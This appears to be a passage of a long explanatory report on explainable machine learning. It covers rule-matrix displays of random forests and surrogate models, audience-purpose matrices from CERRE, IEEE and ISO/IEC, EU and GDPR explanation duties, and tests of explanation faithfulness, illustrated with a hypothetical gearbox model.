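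The global view shows all the rules at once. Each condition appears as a bar in the colour of the rule's answer, and the bar's position shows where the condition's interval lies between the feature's lowest and highest values. Users can sort the rows by coverage, certainty or answer, and the columns by feature importance. Popolin Neto's main example is a forest of 128 trees, trained on measurements of breast-tissue cells from 569 patients. It has 3,278 rules and 30 features, and its test accuracy was 99%. After he hid the rules with low coverage, the matrix showed that low values of the most important features generally went with benign tumours and high values with malignant ones.

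Two local views explain a single case. One lists the rules the forest used, one per tree, with a dashed line marking the case's value in each column. Another column keeps a running total of the votes, so an auditor can see how close the decision was. The forest misclassified only one test patient, labelling a malignant tumour as benign with a probability of 55%.

The other local view finds, for each tree, the rule with a different answer that the case comes closest to satisfying. The distance to a rule is

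Δ = Σ (distance from the case's value to the nearest limit of the interval) / (range of the feature in the training data)

where the sum runs over the features and a value already inside its interval adds nothing. Popolin Neto illustrates this with an imaginary bank manager and a real data set of 1,000 customers. The forest, which had 1,273 rules and an accuracy of 81%, rejected a loan application. Lowering the amount from $1,207 to $867 and the number of instalments from 24 to 15 changed its recommendation to approval. Somebody has to run the altered case through the whole forest to confirm such a result, because each distance concerns one tree and the others may outvote it.

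Each row in an ExMatrix display is an exact copy of a rule in the random forest, but no single row determines the forest's answer.

Thirteen people with a background in machine learning tested the displays, with the names of the features hidden. Ten found the correct pattern in the global view, and ten correctly answered the question about the rules used for one case. The view of smallest changes was harder, and its two questions received eight and six correct answers. Guessing among the four options would have produced about three correct answers per question. Popolin Neto attributes the low scores partly to the fact that using this view requires knowledge of random forests, which only 30% of the participants knew in depth. The study did not compare the displays with any alternative, and its participants were not making real decisions, unlike the clinicians for whom others later adapted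 the method.

### Rules fitted to a black box

A neural network has no paths to copy, so *RuleMatrix* (Ming, Qu and Bertini, 2018) uses a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one so that people can read the simple one instead. RuleMatrix fits its surrogate to the whole model, whereas LIME fits one around a single case.

The program first estimates how the features are distributed in the training data, including how they vary together. It then draws artificial cases from that distribution, runs the network on them, and trains a list of rules to reproduce the network's outputs. The artificial cases make up for a shortage of data and show how the network behaves on inputs outside the training set.

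The rules in RuleMatrix form an ordered list, and each applies only if none of the earlier ones do. Row 5 means "if these conditions hold and rows 1 to 4 do not apply", so a reader who looks at that row alone will misunderstand it. ExMatrix users can sort the rows as they like, but reordering a RuleMatrix list would change its meaning.

Each cell contains a small chart of the feature's distribution, with a grey box over the interval that satisfies the condition. Colour identifies the answer, which appears at the end of the row with its probability. Columns are ordered by how many cases each feature helped to separate. A diagram beside the matrix shows how many cases each rule removes from the stream. To explain one case, the user enters its values, and the program displays the network's own prediction and highlights the rule that the case satisfies.

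The quality of such a matrix depends on its fidelity, the share of cases for which the rules R give the same answer as the model F:

fidelity(R) = (number of cases with R(x) = F(x)) / (number of cases)

The consultant's two gearbox rules have a fidelity of 75% at the threshold of 0.8. Fidelity measures how closely rules match the model, so rules can have perfect fidelity to a model that is often wrong.

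Ming and colleagues measured fidelity on seven public data sets, for neural networks of three depths and for support vector machines, another type of classifier. Average fidelity ranged from 86.8% to 97.9%. It was lowest for a network with four hidden layers that sorted abalones, a kind of shellfish, into age groups, where the rules disagreed with the network on more than one animal in eight. On data from a bank's marketing campaign, fidelity fell from 96.4% for a network with one hidden layer to 89.1% for one with four. Adding artificial cases generally raised fidelity but made the list of rules longer, and Ming and colleagues suggest stopping at around 60 rules.

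An average fidelity can hide a type of case that the rules always get wrong. Suppose that, of 100 gearboxes, ten have high vibration and hot oil, two have high vibration and cool oil, and the rest have low vibration. At the threshold of 0.8, the consultant's rules have a fidelity of 98%, although they misdescribe the model for every gearbox with high vibration and cool oil. RuleMatrix shows the fidelity of each rule separately, and for the "stop" rule it is 10/12, or 83%. But the program colours anything above 80% green, so the operator would see a reassuring green next to the faulty rule. A plant could reasonably set a much stricter limit.

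A case study by Ming and colleagues suggests that fitted rules can be used more safely as a guide to where to test the model. They trained a network to recognise diabetes in data from 768 women and fitted 22 rules to it, with a fidelity of 91%. The rules suggested that patients without any strong indicator might be difficult to classify. The researchers selected 62 such patients and found that the network was right about only 56% of them, compared with 79% of the whole training set. They checked the network's own predictions, so this finding does not depend on the surrogate. Adding 31 training cases from this group raised the average test accuracy over ten runs from 72.4% to 75.5%, or about six more patients classified correctly in a test set of 192.

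In a user study with 20 rules for a diabetes network, nine participants, mostly computer-science students, gave 120 correct answers out of 126. Some of the errors came from misreading "29 < x" as "x < 29" in the answer options. The participants could read the matrix after a short tutorial, but Ming and colleagues had not fully tested it with experts such as doctors. According to *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021), there were still no known controlled experiments on either RuleMatrix or ExMatrix three years later.

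### Selecting from thousands of rules

Ming and colleagues confirmed that people could read their display only for lists of fewer than 60 rules and 20 features. The forest for breast tumours has 3,278 rules, more than the 2,160 rows of pixels on a 4K screen. Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* that the rows of ExMatrix quickly become too small. ExMatrix users can hide rules with low coverage to make the general pattern clearer, but this removes the rules for unusual cases, which may be the reason for having the model in a safety system.

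*RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that displays 80 rules at a time. The program selects them to reproduce together the predictions of the full set, and to include anomalous rules, whose answers are surprising given their conditions. To find anomalous rules, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts a rule's answer from its conditions. If the model gives the rule's actual answer probability p, the rule's anomaly score is 1 − p. The program also links each hidden rule to the most similar visible one, so a user can select a few visible rules and bring up others like them.

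RuleExplorer keeps every rule, but its first screen shows a selection that only approximates the model. Li and colleagues tested it on twelve models with between 2,126 and 52,455 rules. The 80 selected rules gave the same answer as the full model in 83.5% to 97.4% of cases, compared with 77.2% to 97.0% for RuleMatrix when limited to 80 rules. At the lower end, the selection misrepresented about a sixth of the model's decisions, even though its rules were exact copies of the model's. A selection of exact rules is therefore also a surrogate, and its fidelity needs to be reported with it.

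The anomalous rules proved useful in a case study on credit cards, in which a bank account manager and a data scientist examined a forest with 7,085 rules. The most anomalous rule approved young, single, unemployed applicants with fairly low incomes. It covered only one applicant, recorded as an 18-year-old with ten years' work experience. The bank manager thought the training data had wrongly labelled this applicant as approved. Filtering out rules with low coverage would have hidden the rule. Of the 20 most anomalous rules, the pair traced two to wrong labels and 16 to accidental associations in the data. After they corrected labels and added training cases, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.6%. However, the test set included artificial cases that the same two people had labelled, so part of the gain may reflect the model's agreement with their judgement.

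Six experts who tried RuleExplorer were satisfied with it, but Li and colleagues have not compared it with the older displays in a user study. The selection took about a minute for the credit-card forest but three to four hours for a stock-trading model with 81,000 rules.

*Forest-ORE* (2024) also searches a forest for an optimal set of rules, on the grounds that explanations of single predictions generally give no overview of the model. Sondag and colleagues group whole trees instead. They measure the distance between two trees by comparing their predictions and the intervals in their rules. The order of the tests does not affect the distance, so two trees with the same rules have a distance of zero even if one tests vibration first and the other temperature. The user sees one summary for each group and can open it to inspect the individual trees. The summary blurs the exact thresholds on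 which similar trees differ, and the prediction for a case near a threshold may depend on them. But an auditor can see whether most trees use similar rules and which trees are outliers.

### The argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should avoid surrogates altogether when the stakes are high (*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, 2019). She reasons that an explanation separate from the model must be wrong in some cases, because one that always matched the model could replace it. People who rely on the explanation generally can't tell which cases it gets wrong, and she considers this unacceptable when a mistake could deprive someone of their liberty or life. She also argues that, for data with meaningful features, such as criminal records or blood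 tests, a carefully built simple model is usually about as accurate as a complex one, so there is little reason to accept the risk of a wrong explanation.

The fidelity figures above support the premise about imperfect explanations. The premise about accuracy is more disputable, and it matters because a plant that gave up accuracy for readability would replace errors in the explanation with errors in the decisions. Ming and colleagues maintain that readable models often perform worse than complex ones. They cite a hospital project in which a neural network did significantly better than logistic regression, a simple weighted formula, but medical experts thought the network too risky to use on patients. The example is evidence against Rudin's premise about accuracy, although the experts made the choice she recommends.

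For tables of measurements, the gap may be smaller than this example suggests. Sondag and colleagues note that models made of decision trees still outperform neural networks on such data, although a forest often does better than a single tree. The choice is then between one tree and a few hundred, and an organisation can test both on the same cases to see how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using the more readable single tree. If a short list of rules misses no more failures than the forest, it is hard to justify the forest.

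Rule matrices are harder to interpret when the data are images, sound or free text. Ming and colleagues accept that rules are only as interpretable as the features in them, which limits their method in image classification and speech recognition. A condition such as "pixel 4,017 is brighter than 0.3" is exact, but a radiologist could not interpret it. Rudin instead builds networks that are readable in another way, for example by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples. Such a network may be easier to inspect, but its reasoning would not fit into a rule matrix with a column for each pixel.

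### When a model counts as readable

A further objection is that a model can belong to a readable type and still be too large for anyone to understand. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* proposes a test for this. It divides a model into parts and asks for a claim about what each part does, with evidence that the claim is true. A model is inherently explainable if four conditions are met:

- every claim about a single part is valid;
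- these claims cover every part of the model;
- further valid claims explain how the parts combine;
- the explanation as a whole leads from the model's inputs to its outputs.

The test is sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way.

A small decision tree passes because each path is a claim about when the tree gives a certain answer, the tree's structure is the evidence for that claim, and the paths combine simply, since exactly one applies to any case. The two gearbox rules pass for the same reasons at the threshold of 0.6.

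A regression with 10,000 features is a harder case. Anyone can read each feature's coefficient, and the model just adds up the contributions, but most people couldn't tell from this which features matter or why the model makes a particular prediction. The model might still pass if its features fell into meaningful groups, such as laboratory results and medications, that somebody could explain one at a time.

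A large random forest seems to be in much the same position. Each of the 3,278 rows for the breast-tumour forest is a valid claim about one path, and the evidence for it is in the tree. It is also true that 128 trees vote, but a doctor learns little about the model as a whole from that. ExMatrix can make a forest easier to inspect without making it readable in Rudin's sense.

Dense neural networks, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, have no obvious parts to explain. Even a small one with four inputs, two layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, which can be grouped into about 10¹⁰¹ different subsets. Some subsets may do something a person could describe, but searching all of them is impossible. A sparse network, which has few connections, has more natural places to divide it.

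The paper's full example is PREDICT, a model that estimates a patient's risk of cardiovascular disease over five years. About a third of New Zealand's primary-care practices use it. The model has 12 predictors and three interaction terms. Its explanation consists of 12 claims about single predictors, four about groups of predictors and one about the model as a whole. One claim, supported by the model's coefficient for age, is that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7% to 8%. The researchers drafted the explanation with generative AI tools and checked it by hand against the original publications. PREDICT is a good example of a readable model in routine medical use, though the paper does not compare its accuracy with that of a more complex model.

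A model can pass the test and still predict badly, since a person can explain a bad model completely and accurately. The audience also decides what counts as understandable and which evidence is good enough. One auditor might accept a list of 40 rules that another finds too long. The explanation of PREDICT is meant for academics experienced with predictive models, and a doctor or a patient would need a different one.

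## Matrices of who needs which explanation

A doctor and a patient need different explanations of PREDICT, and someone has to decide beforehand which explanation each will get. An audience-purpose matrix records these decisions. A plant could fill one in for a model for its gearboxes before anyone trains the model.

### The CERRE matrix

Winston Maxwell, who teaches law at Télécom Paris, and Bruno Dumas, a computer scientist at the University of Namur, designed the matrix in CERRE's report. They went through EU and French rules on algorithms and asked whom each rule helps, and with what. This gave them four audiences: data science teams, human operators, people affected by a decision, and a combined group of regulators, judges and auditors. It also gave them five purposes:

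- controlling system performance, which includes finding out where the system is weak;
- evaluating individual results, so that someone can catch an error before acting on it;
- empowerment, or closing a gap in information, as when a hotel wants to know how a booking site ranks it;
- contestability, which means that people can challenge decisions about them;
- transparency of public administration.

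For each cell, the designer asks whether an explanation matters to that audience for that purpose and, if so, whether it should be global, local or both. The first worked example is a social media site whose system flags possible terrorist content for a human operator to review.

| Audience | Controlling performance | Evaluating results | Empowerment | Contestability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science team | global and local | | | |
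| Human operator | global and local | local | | |
| Person affected | | | global | global and local |
| Regulator or judge | global and local | local | | global and local |

The fifth column, for public administration, is empty in this example. The second example is a system that police use to detect terrorism risks. Its matrix is the same except that the citizen and the regulator need global and local explanations for public transparency. The two matrices differ in only two of 20 cells, although a false alert may lead to someone losing a post in the first example and their liberty in the second. The matrix doesn't show how much is at stake, which is why Maxwell and Dumas want organisations to fill it in as part of a risk assessment.

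Calling an explanation "local" also leaves most of its design open. It could be a full row of a contribution matrix or a one-line warning, depending on what the report calls the operational context. Maxwell and Dumas distinguish four. During design and testing, experts have plenty of time. A "human in the loop" approves each output before it is acted on, usually quickly, like a bank officer who checks money-laundering alerts. A "human on the loop" watches a running system and can stop it, so they have time only for critical information. In a later challenge or investigation, there is less time pressure.

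Once the matrix is complete, designers test a possible explanation for each filled cell on people from its intended audience. According to the report, four or five participants are sometimes enough, but other cases need dozens or hundreds. The supplier can propose default explanations, but the organisation that uses the system should test and adjust them. Maxwell and Dumas say both should record the options they rejected, because a simplified explanation can later look like an attempt to hide something.

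Sometimes no acceptable explanation exists for a cell, and this can rule out the model. It did in the police example, which rests on *Ligue des droits humains*, a 2022 judgment of the EU Court of Justice about screening for terrorism risks. On the CERRE report's reading, the Court held that such screening must use criteria set in advance because machine learning could not give a reviewer the individual reasons behind an alert, or give the citizen enough to challenge it. Rudin reaches a similar position by a different route, but a plant could apply the Court's reasoning without accepting her general argument. If the operator must have a reason for each alarm and the supplier can't provide one, the plant needs another model.

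### A matrix for the gearbox

The gearbox model has no applicants or customers, so the matrix below omits the columns for empowerment, contestability and public administration. For each of the four remaining audiences, it describes what the explanation contains, because the labels "global" and "local" would be too vague to use in an order to a supplier.

| Audience | Situation | To control the model's performance | To evaluate one result |
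|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | testing, with days available | contribution matrix for the test gearboxes, with its reference input | |
| Maintenance operator | deciding on a stop within minutes | short list of what the model ignores, such as age | the smallest change that would bring the score below 0.6 |
| Accident investigator | weeks after a failure | the model version and stopping threshold in force that day | logged inputs, score and contributions, and whatever the operator saw |
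| Regulator | periodic inspection | average and largest contribution of each feature, with test results | |

The operator's cell could have held a row of the contribution matrix instead. For gearbox 1, which scores 1.0, that row is 0.6 for vibration and 0.3 for temperature. An operator who can cool the oil but can't reduce the vibration without a shutdown might cool the oil and carry on. Cooling lowers the score to 0.6, still high enough to require a stop. Reducing the vibration is the smallest sufficient change, and it lowers the score to 0.3. Both explanations are local and correct, but only the smallest sufficient change answers the operator's question.

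The investigator needs the explanation as it stood on the day. If the row were recalculated later with hot oil as the reference, temperature would have no share in the score, and the investigator might wonder why the operator had bothered with the oil.

Two cells are blank because the engineer tests the model as a whole and leaves single alarms to the operator, and the regulator inspects the plant's procedures rather than each stop. Another plant might reasonably fill them in, for example if its operators refer doubtful alarms to the engineer.

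### Schemes that grade transparency by audience

In 2021, the engineering association IEEE published standard 7001 on the transparency of autonomous systems. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), who helped write the draft, describe it in *IEEE P7001*. The draft sets a separate transparency scale, from 0 (none) to 5, for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, a page from the standards body IEEE SA, confirms that the published version also has five levels for each group. The draft's levels for robots include the following, in abridged form.

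| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | user manual | recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | interactive manual or simulation | time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements |
| 3 | a function that answers "why did you just do that?" | log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | a function that answers "what would you do if …?" | log that includes the reasons for those decisions |
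| 5 | not defined | tools for visualising the log |

A system complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a robot that comes with only a user manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a claim of compliance misleading on its own and want suppliers to state the level for every group.

They also give a fictional example of a company that designs a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals. The company chooses level 3 for accident investigators and records that it needs nothing higher because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. Recording such reasons is a good habit, and a plant could do the same for its blank cells. The gearbox model, however, learned its rule from data, so by the same logic an investigator would probably need level 4, with the reasons in the log.

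IEEE's scheme has no columns for purposes. Winfield and colleagues report that the working group sometimes found it hard to foresee why a stakeholder group would want transparency, and that without a purpose it was hard to decide what to require or how to measure compliance. This is a fairly strong argument for including columns for purposes, as CERRE does.

The ISO/IEC (2025) technical specification distinguishes more audiences, including platform providers, data providers and policy makers. It describes each audience's needs using properties such as the audience's expertise and the scope, completeness and depth of the information. The explanation can be numeric, visual, textual, structured, example-based or interactive. The gearbox operator's cell might therefore read "maintenance training, local, partial, short text". Because the specification is guidance, a supplier could leave the cell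 empty without violating it.

### Types of explanation and official forms

The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sorts explanations by content. The ICO's *Documentation* page uses six types:

- rationale, the reasons for a decision;
- responsibility, who built and runs the system and whom to contact;
- data, what information went into the system and where it came from;
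- fairness, how the organisation checked for bias;
- safety and performance, how accurate and reliable the system is;
- impact, what the system may do to people.

The ICO's page is in effect a matrix of stages by explanation types. For each of eight stages, from the decision to use AI to the delivery of an explanation, it lists what to document and which types this supports. The stage that covers tools for extracting explanations supports only rationale and responsibility, while fairness draws on seven of the eight stages. An organisation that bought an excellent contribution matrix would still have most of the ICO's list to complete, although the regulator lets each organisation judge how much it needs.

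For models that people can't read, the ICO suggests recording how staff will see the limitations and uncertainty of the explanation tool. Most official forms cover how good the model is but not how good its explanations are. Virginia ODGA's *AI Model Card*, the state's explainability template, has fields for the model's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score, but none for the accuracy of its explanations. Its fields for the explanations themselves are "feature importance scores" for the global explanation and "feature contribution scores" for the local one. The second field is odd on a form that describes a whole model, because every case has its own contributions. The form allows an agency to enter either a sample row or a link to a full contribution matrix.

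Under *Statement 5* of Australia's technical standard for government AI, agencies must provide a global explanation of the system, including its capabilities and limitations, but they only "should" provide local explanations of its outputs to end users. The statement also suggests "persona level explainability adhering to need-to-know principles", which means tailoring explanations to roles while limiting what each role learns. This limit seems harmless for a gearbox, but an accident investigator should not have to argue for access to an explanation.

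*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips and colleagues, 2021), from the US standards institute NIST, sets the same four requirements for every explanation, whoever receives it. The system has to give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and the intended audience has to be able to understand the explanation. The explanation must also be faithful, meaning that it correctly reflects how the system arrived at the output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

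### Cells that the law requires

Maxwell and Dumas analysed the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. They objected that it called for detailed global explanations but never mentioned local ones. The Act the EU adopted in 2024 goes somewhat further.

Article 13 covers what the supplier of a high-risk system tells the organisation that uses it. The system must be transparent enough for that organisation to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must include the system's accuracy, its known risks and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that explains its output. A supplier whose system lacks this ability could argue that it has nothing to describe. In the matrix, the article mainly fills the operator's cell for controlling performance.

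Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can interpret its output correctly, with the interpretation tools available. CERRE's report treats similar wording in the draft as an indirect demand for local explanations, since an operator can rarely interpret a single alarm from a description of the whole system. That reading is sensible, but the text is open enough that a supplier could disagree.

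Article 86, which was not in the Commission's proposal, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right fills the contestability cell in the row for people affected. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III but excludes critical infrastructure, which includes safety components in the supply of electricity. If a power station used the gearbox model as a safety component, Articles 13 and 14 would apply to it, but Article 86 would not entitle anyone to an explanation of a shutdown. Article 12 would also require the system to log events automatically but, unlike IEEE's level 4, would not require the reasons behind them.

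The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, but depends on the same classification of high-risk systems. Anyone who wants to rely on it before December 2027 should get legal advice.

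The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed over whether this meant global explanations, local ones or both. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled on the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, case C-203/22. The case arose after a mobile-phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

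The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data to reach that result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. Telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, and this is the kind of explanation in the gearbox operator's cell. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show the information to the court or the data-protection authority, which then weighs both sides' interests.

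A company can't necessarily avoid this duty by having an employee sign off on each decision. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the Court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

French administrative law is stricter about what an explanation must contain. If an algorithm contributed to a public body's decision about a person, that person can ask for all the parameters and, where relevant, their weights, as applied to the case. For a simple weighted formula, the answer would look much like a row of a contribution matrix, but a literal answer for a large neural network would run to millions of numbers.

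The rules on personal data do not apply to the gearbox, because its sensor readings concern no identifiable person. Most of the cells in its matrix are there because the plant needs them. If a lawyer filled in only the cells required by law, the accident investigator would have little more than a log.

### Whether audiences make good rows

Some researchers doubt that people's roles predict which explanations they need. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) compares three groups of stakeholders in generative AI and finds that their needs and goals are more similar than different. All three want transparency mainly to judge how accurate a system is and how much to trust it. The groups differ more in how well current practice serves them, and these differences follow how much influence each group has over the systems. On this evidence, adding rows to a matrix may matter less than making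 sure people in the existing rows can find and use what the organisation provides.

*Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022), a guide to transparency for regulated organisations, argues for starting with the audience but acknowledges that needs can vary even within one group. In one of its examples, an auditor uses an explanation to check that a system treats groups fairly, and a practitioner uses one to find bias while building the system. The purpose is almost the same in both rows, and one table of contributions might serve both.

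These findings suggest that a matrix doesn't need a separate explanation in every cell, but its rows are still useful. The gearbox engineer and the regulator could work from the same contribution matrix, but the operator, who has only minutes to decide, could not. In that example, the time available separates the audiences more clearly than their job titles do. A plant might therefore do better to define the rows by situation, such as "deciding on a stop at night", and list everyone who might face each one.

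### A complete table of false explanations

Suppose a supplier fills every cell of the gearbox matrix, but every explanation makes the same mistake of giving weight to age, which the model ignores. For gearbox 2, which is old and has high vibration and cool oil, the supplier gives contributions of 0.2 for vibration and 0.3 for age, when the correct figures are 0.5 and 0. The row still adds up to 0.5, as it should. The operator reads that the score would fall below 0.6 if the gearbox were new. The log preserves this explanation for the investigator, and the regulator receives a summary that ranks age as an important feature. Each audience can understand its explanation, and each explanation fits its purpose. The explanations also agree with one another and sound right, since old gearboxes do fail more often. Plant managers who believed them might replace old gearboxes and tolerate high vibration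 in new ones.

This table could pass under most of the published schemes. CERRE's user tests rely on participants "as the final judges", and participants would probably find the false explanation clear and satisfying. IEEE's definition of transparency requires information to be honest, which excludes anything false or deceptive. But an assessor assigns a level by checking whether the required feature is demonstrably present, and a false answer to "why did you just do that?" still shows that the feature exists. Virginia's form has space for the wrong scores but no field for recording a check on them.

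Two of the sources set a higher standard. NIST's principle of explanation accuracy rules out the supplier's table, and so would the Court's phrase "actually applied" if the case concerned a person. Neither includes a method an auditor could use to detect the mistake. ISO/IEC's draft of March 2025 comes closer with behavioural accuracy, which measures the agreement between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's real decisions. A reader of the false contributions would expect a new gearbox with high vibration and cool oil to score 0.3 and keep running, but the model scores it 0.6 and stops it. The measure would catch the mistake on that gearbox but not on gearbox 2, where both the explanation and the model lead to a stop.

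Defenders of the audience-purpose matrix can reply that it specifies which explanations an organisation needs, and that someone must separately verify that the explanations delivered are true. Engineers already separate these tasks. Winfield and colleagues describe one process for specifying a system's transparency and another for assessing it, and ISO/IEC place the evaluation of explanations under verification and validation, separately from each audience's objectives.

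The reply is convincing but incomplete. A table of needs can't be unfaithful to a model that it doesn't describe, and without such a table the plant might verify an explanation that nobody wanted. In practice, though, a specification without acceptance tests is easy to sign off as soon as every box is filled. A plant could guard against this by adding two entries to each filled cell: the test that the explanation has to pass and the name of the person who runs it. For the operator's explanation of gearbox 2, the engineer would change "old" to "new" and run the model again. The score would stay at 0.6, and the engineer would send the table back. With hundreds of sensors whose effects depend on one another, changing one input at a time would miss many mistakes, so the plant would need more elaborate tests.

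## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

The engineer who changed "old" to "new" and reran the gearbox model was testing whether an explanation was faithful. The test compared a claim in the supplier's table with the model's behaviour, so the result did not depend on anyone's opinion of the table. Most published tests work similarly but differ in what they change and what they count as a match. Researchers have found serious flaws in most of them.

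### A testable definition

The definition of faithfulness doesn't specify how to measure it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers should at least measure it separately from plausibility. Others had already drawn the distinction, but many papers confused the two. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will take it for the model's reasoning.

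Jacovi and Goldberg's guidelines rule out much of the evidence that people would naturally use. Human judgment can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with answers marked by experts can't settle it either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should look wrong. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a benchmark on chest X-rays in which seven explanation methods performed significantly worse than radiologists. By Jacovi and Goldberg's reasoning, this result could mean that the methods misdescribed the model or that the model relied on the wrong part of the image.

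Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the explanations that highlight words and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg also treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verification, so the readable models Rudin recommends would need testing too.

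*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness in a way that an engineer could apply, relative to a particular model, a set of changes and a tolerance. The explanation must predict the effect of each change to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Under this definition, calling a table "faithful" is meaningless without specifying the model, changes and tolerance. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree. They expect every explanation of a complex model to fail somewhere because it simplifies, so a single counterexample shows little about whether the explanation is good enough for a given task.

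### Deleting and restoring features

A deletion test sets a feature to its reference value and records how far the output falls. An insertion test starts from the reference input and restores the feature. The results for gearbox 1, with the reference (0, 0, 0), are as follows.

| Feature | Cell in the Shapley matrix | Fall when deleted | Rise when restored alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 0.6 | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
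| Temperature | 0.3 | 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Age | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns rank vibration first, but their values differ because the model adds 0.2 when vibration and temperature are both high. Deleting either feature removes the full 0.2, restoring only one adds none of it, and the matrix splits it equally between the two features' cells. If an auditor measures 0.7 where the matrix has 0.6, the difference therefore comes from this interaction rather than an arithmetic error.

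The difference can still matter to an operator. If the plant stopped gearboxes at a score of 0.65, an operator who read the temperature cell would expect cooling to lower the score from 1.0 to 0.7, which is too high to keep running. But the model would give 0.6 and the machine could keep running, so a tolerance of 0.1 is too loose for that decision.

When a model has thousands of features, researchers usually delete them in order of importance and plot the model's output. This is called pixel-flipping when the features are image pixels. A smaller area under the curve counts as better. For gearbox 1, deleting vibration first lowers the output from 1.0 to 0.3 and then to 0.1, while deleting temperature first lowers it from 1.0 to 0.6 and then to 0.1, so the correct order has the smaller area. But the curve depends only on the order, so a row of (0.89, 0.01, 0) would score as well as (0.6, 0.3,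 0).

A more serious problem is that deletion creates inputs unlike any the model has seen. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect on a network that classified ImageNet photographs. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced with a constant value, the network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on equally damaged photographs reached 63.53%. The damaged photographs evidently still contained most of the information, and the original network failed largely because they were unfamiliar. Engineers who tested a model by setting a running turbine's pressure reading to zero would likewise struggle to tell whether the output changed because the model relied on pressure or because the input was unfamiliar.

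Researchers can also test an explanation by intervening inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such a test on 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP values correlated weakly (about 0.26 to 0.28) with the size of the interventions' effects, and not significantly with the direction of those effects.

### Why one test is not enough

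The choice of deletions can decide which explanation wins. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, discuss a measure called infidelity:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

The predicted fall is the sum of the deleted features' cells. Lower infidelity is better. The table shows the infidelity of the three rows that different methods gave for gearbox 1.

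| Row for gearbox 1 (V, T) | One feature deleted at a time | Both deleted together | All three deletions equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values (0.6, 0.3) | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0067 |
| LIME (0.66, 0.36) | 0.0016 | 0.0144 | 0.0059 |
| Gradient × input (0.7, 0.4) | 0 | 0.0400 | 0.0133 |

Each method has the lowest infidelity in one column, although the model and the formula are the same throughout. A supplier who chose the deletions could therefore make any of the three methods look best.

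Two other common measures apply to explanations that pick out a few important features. Sufficiency is how much the model's output drops when only those features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is how much it drops when those features are deleted, so higher is better. Suppose a model adds 0.8 to its score if at least one of two oil-temperature sensors reads high, and 0.2 if vibration is high. All three readings are high, so the score is 1.0.

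| Explanation | Loss if only this feature remains | Loss if this feature is deleted |
|---|---|---|
| "Temperature sensor 1" | 0.2 | 0 |
| "High vibration" | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The first sensor is the better explanation by sufficiency but the worse one by comprehensiveness, because the model can still use the second sensor when the first is deleted. Safety engineers duplicate sensors on purpose, so an auditor is likely to encounter this case.

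Shanklin and colleagues attribute such conflicts to three choices that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open: which inputs to compare, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They argue that whoever runs the test must justify these choices based on the setting. Their case study is about US lenders, who must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. The legal setting supported some of the choices implicit in one bank's proposed procedure but left others unresolved.

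For the gearbox operator, the most relevant comparison is probably with cool oil, since the operator can cool the oil. If a plant's staff fear one catastrophic mistake more than many small ones, they should report the largest error as well as the average. These choices are easier to defend if the staff make them before seeing the results.

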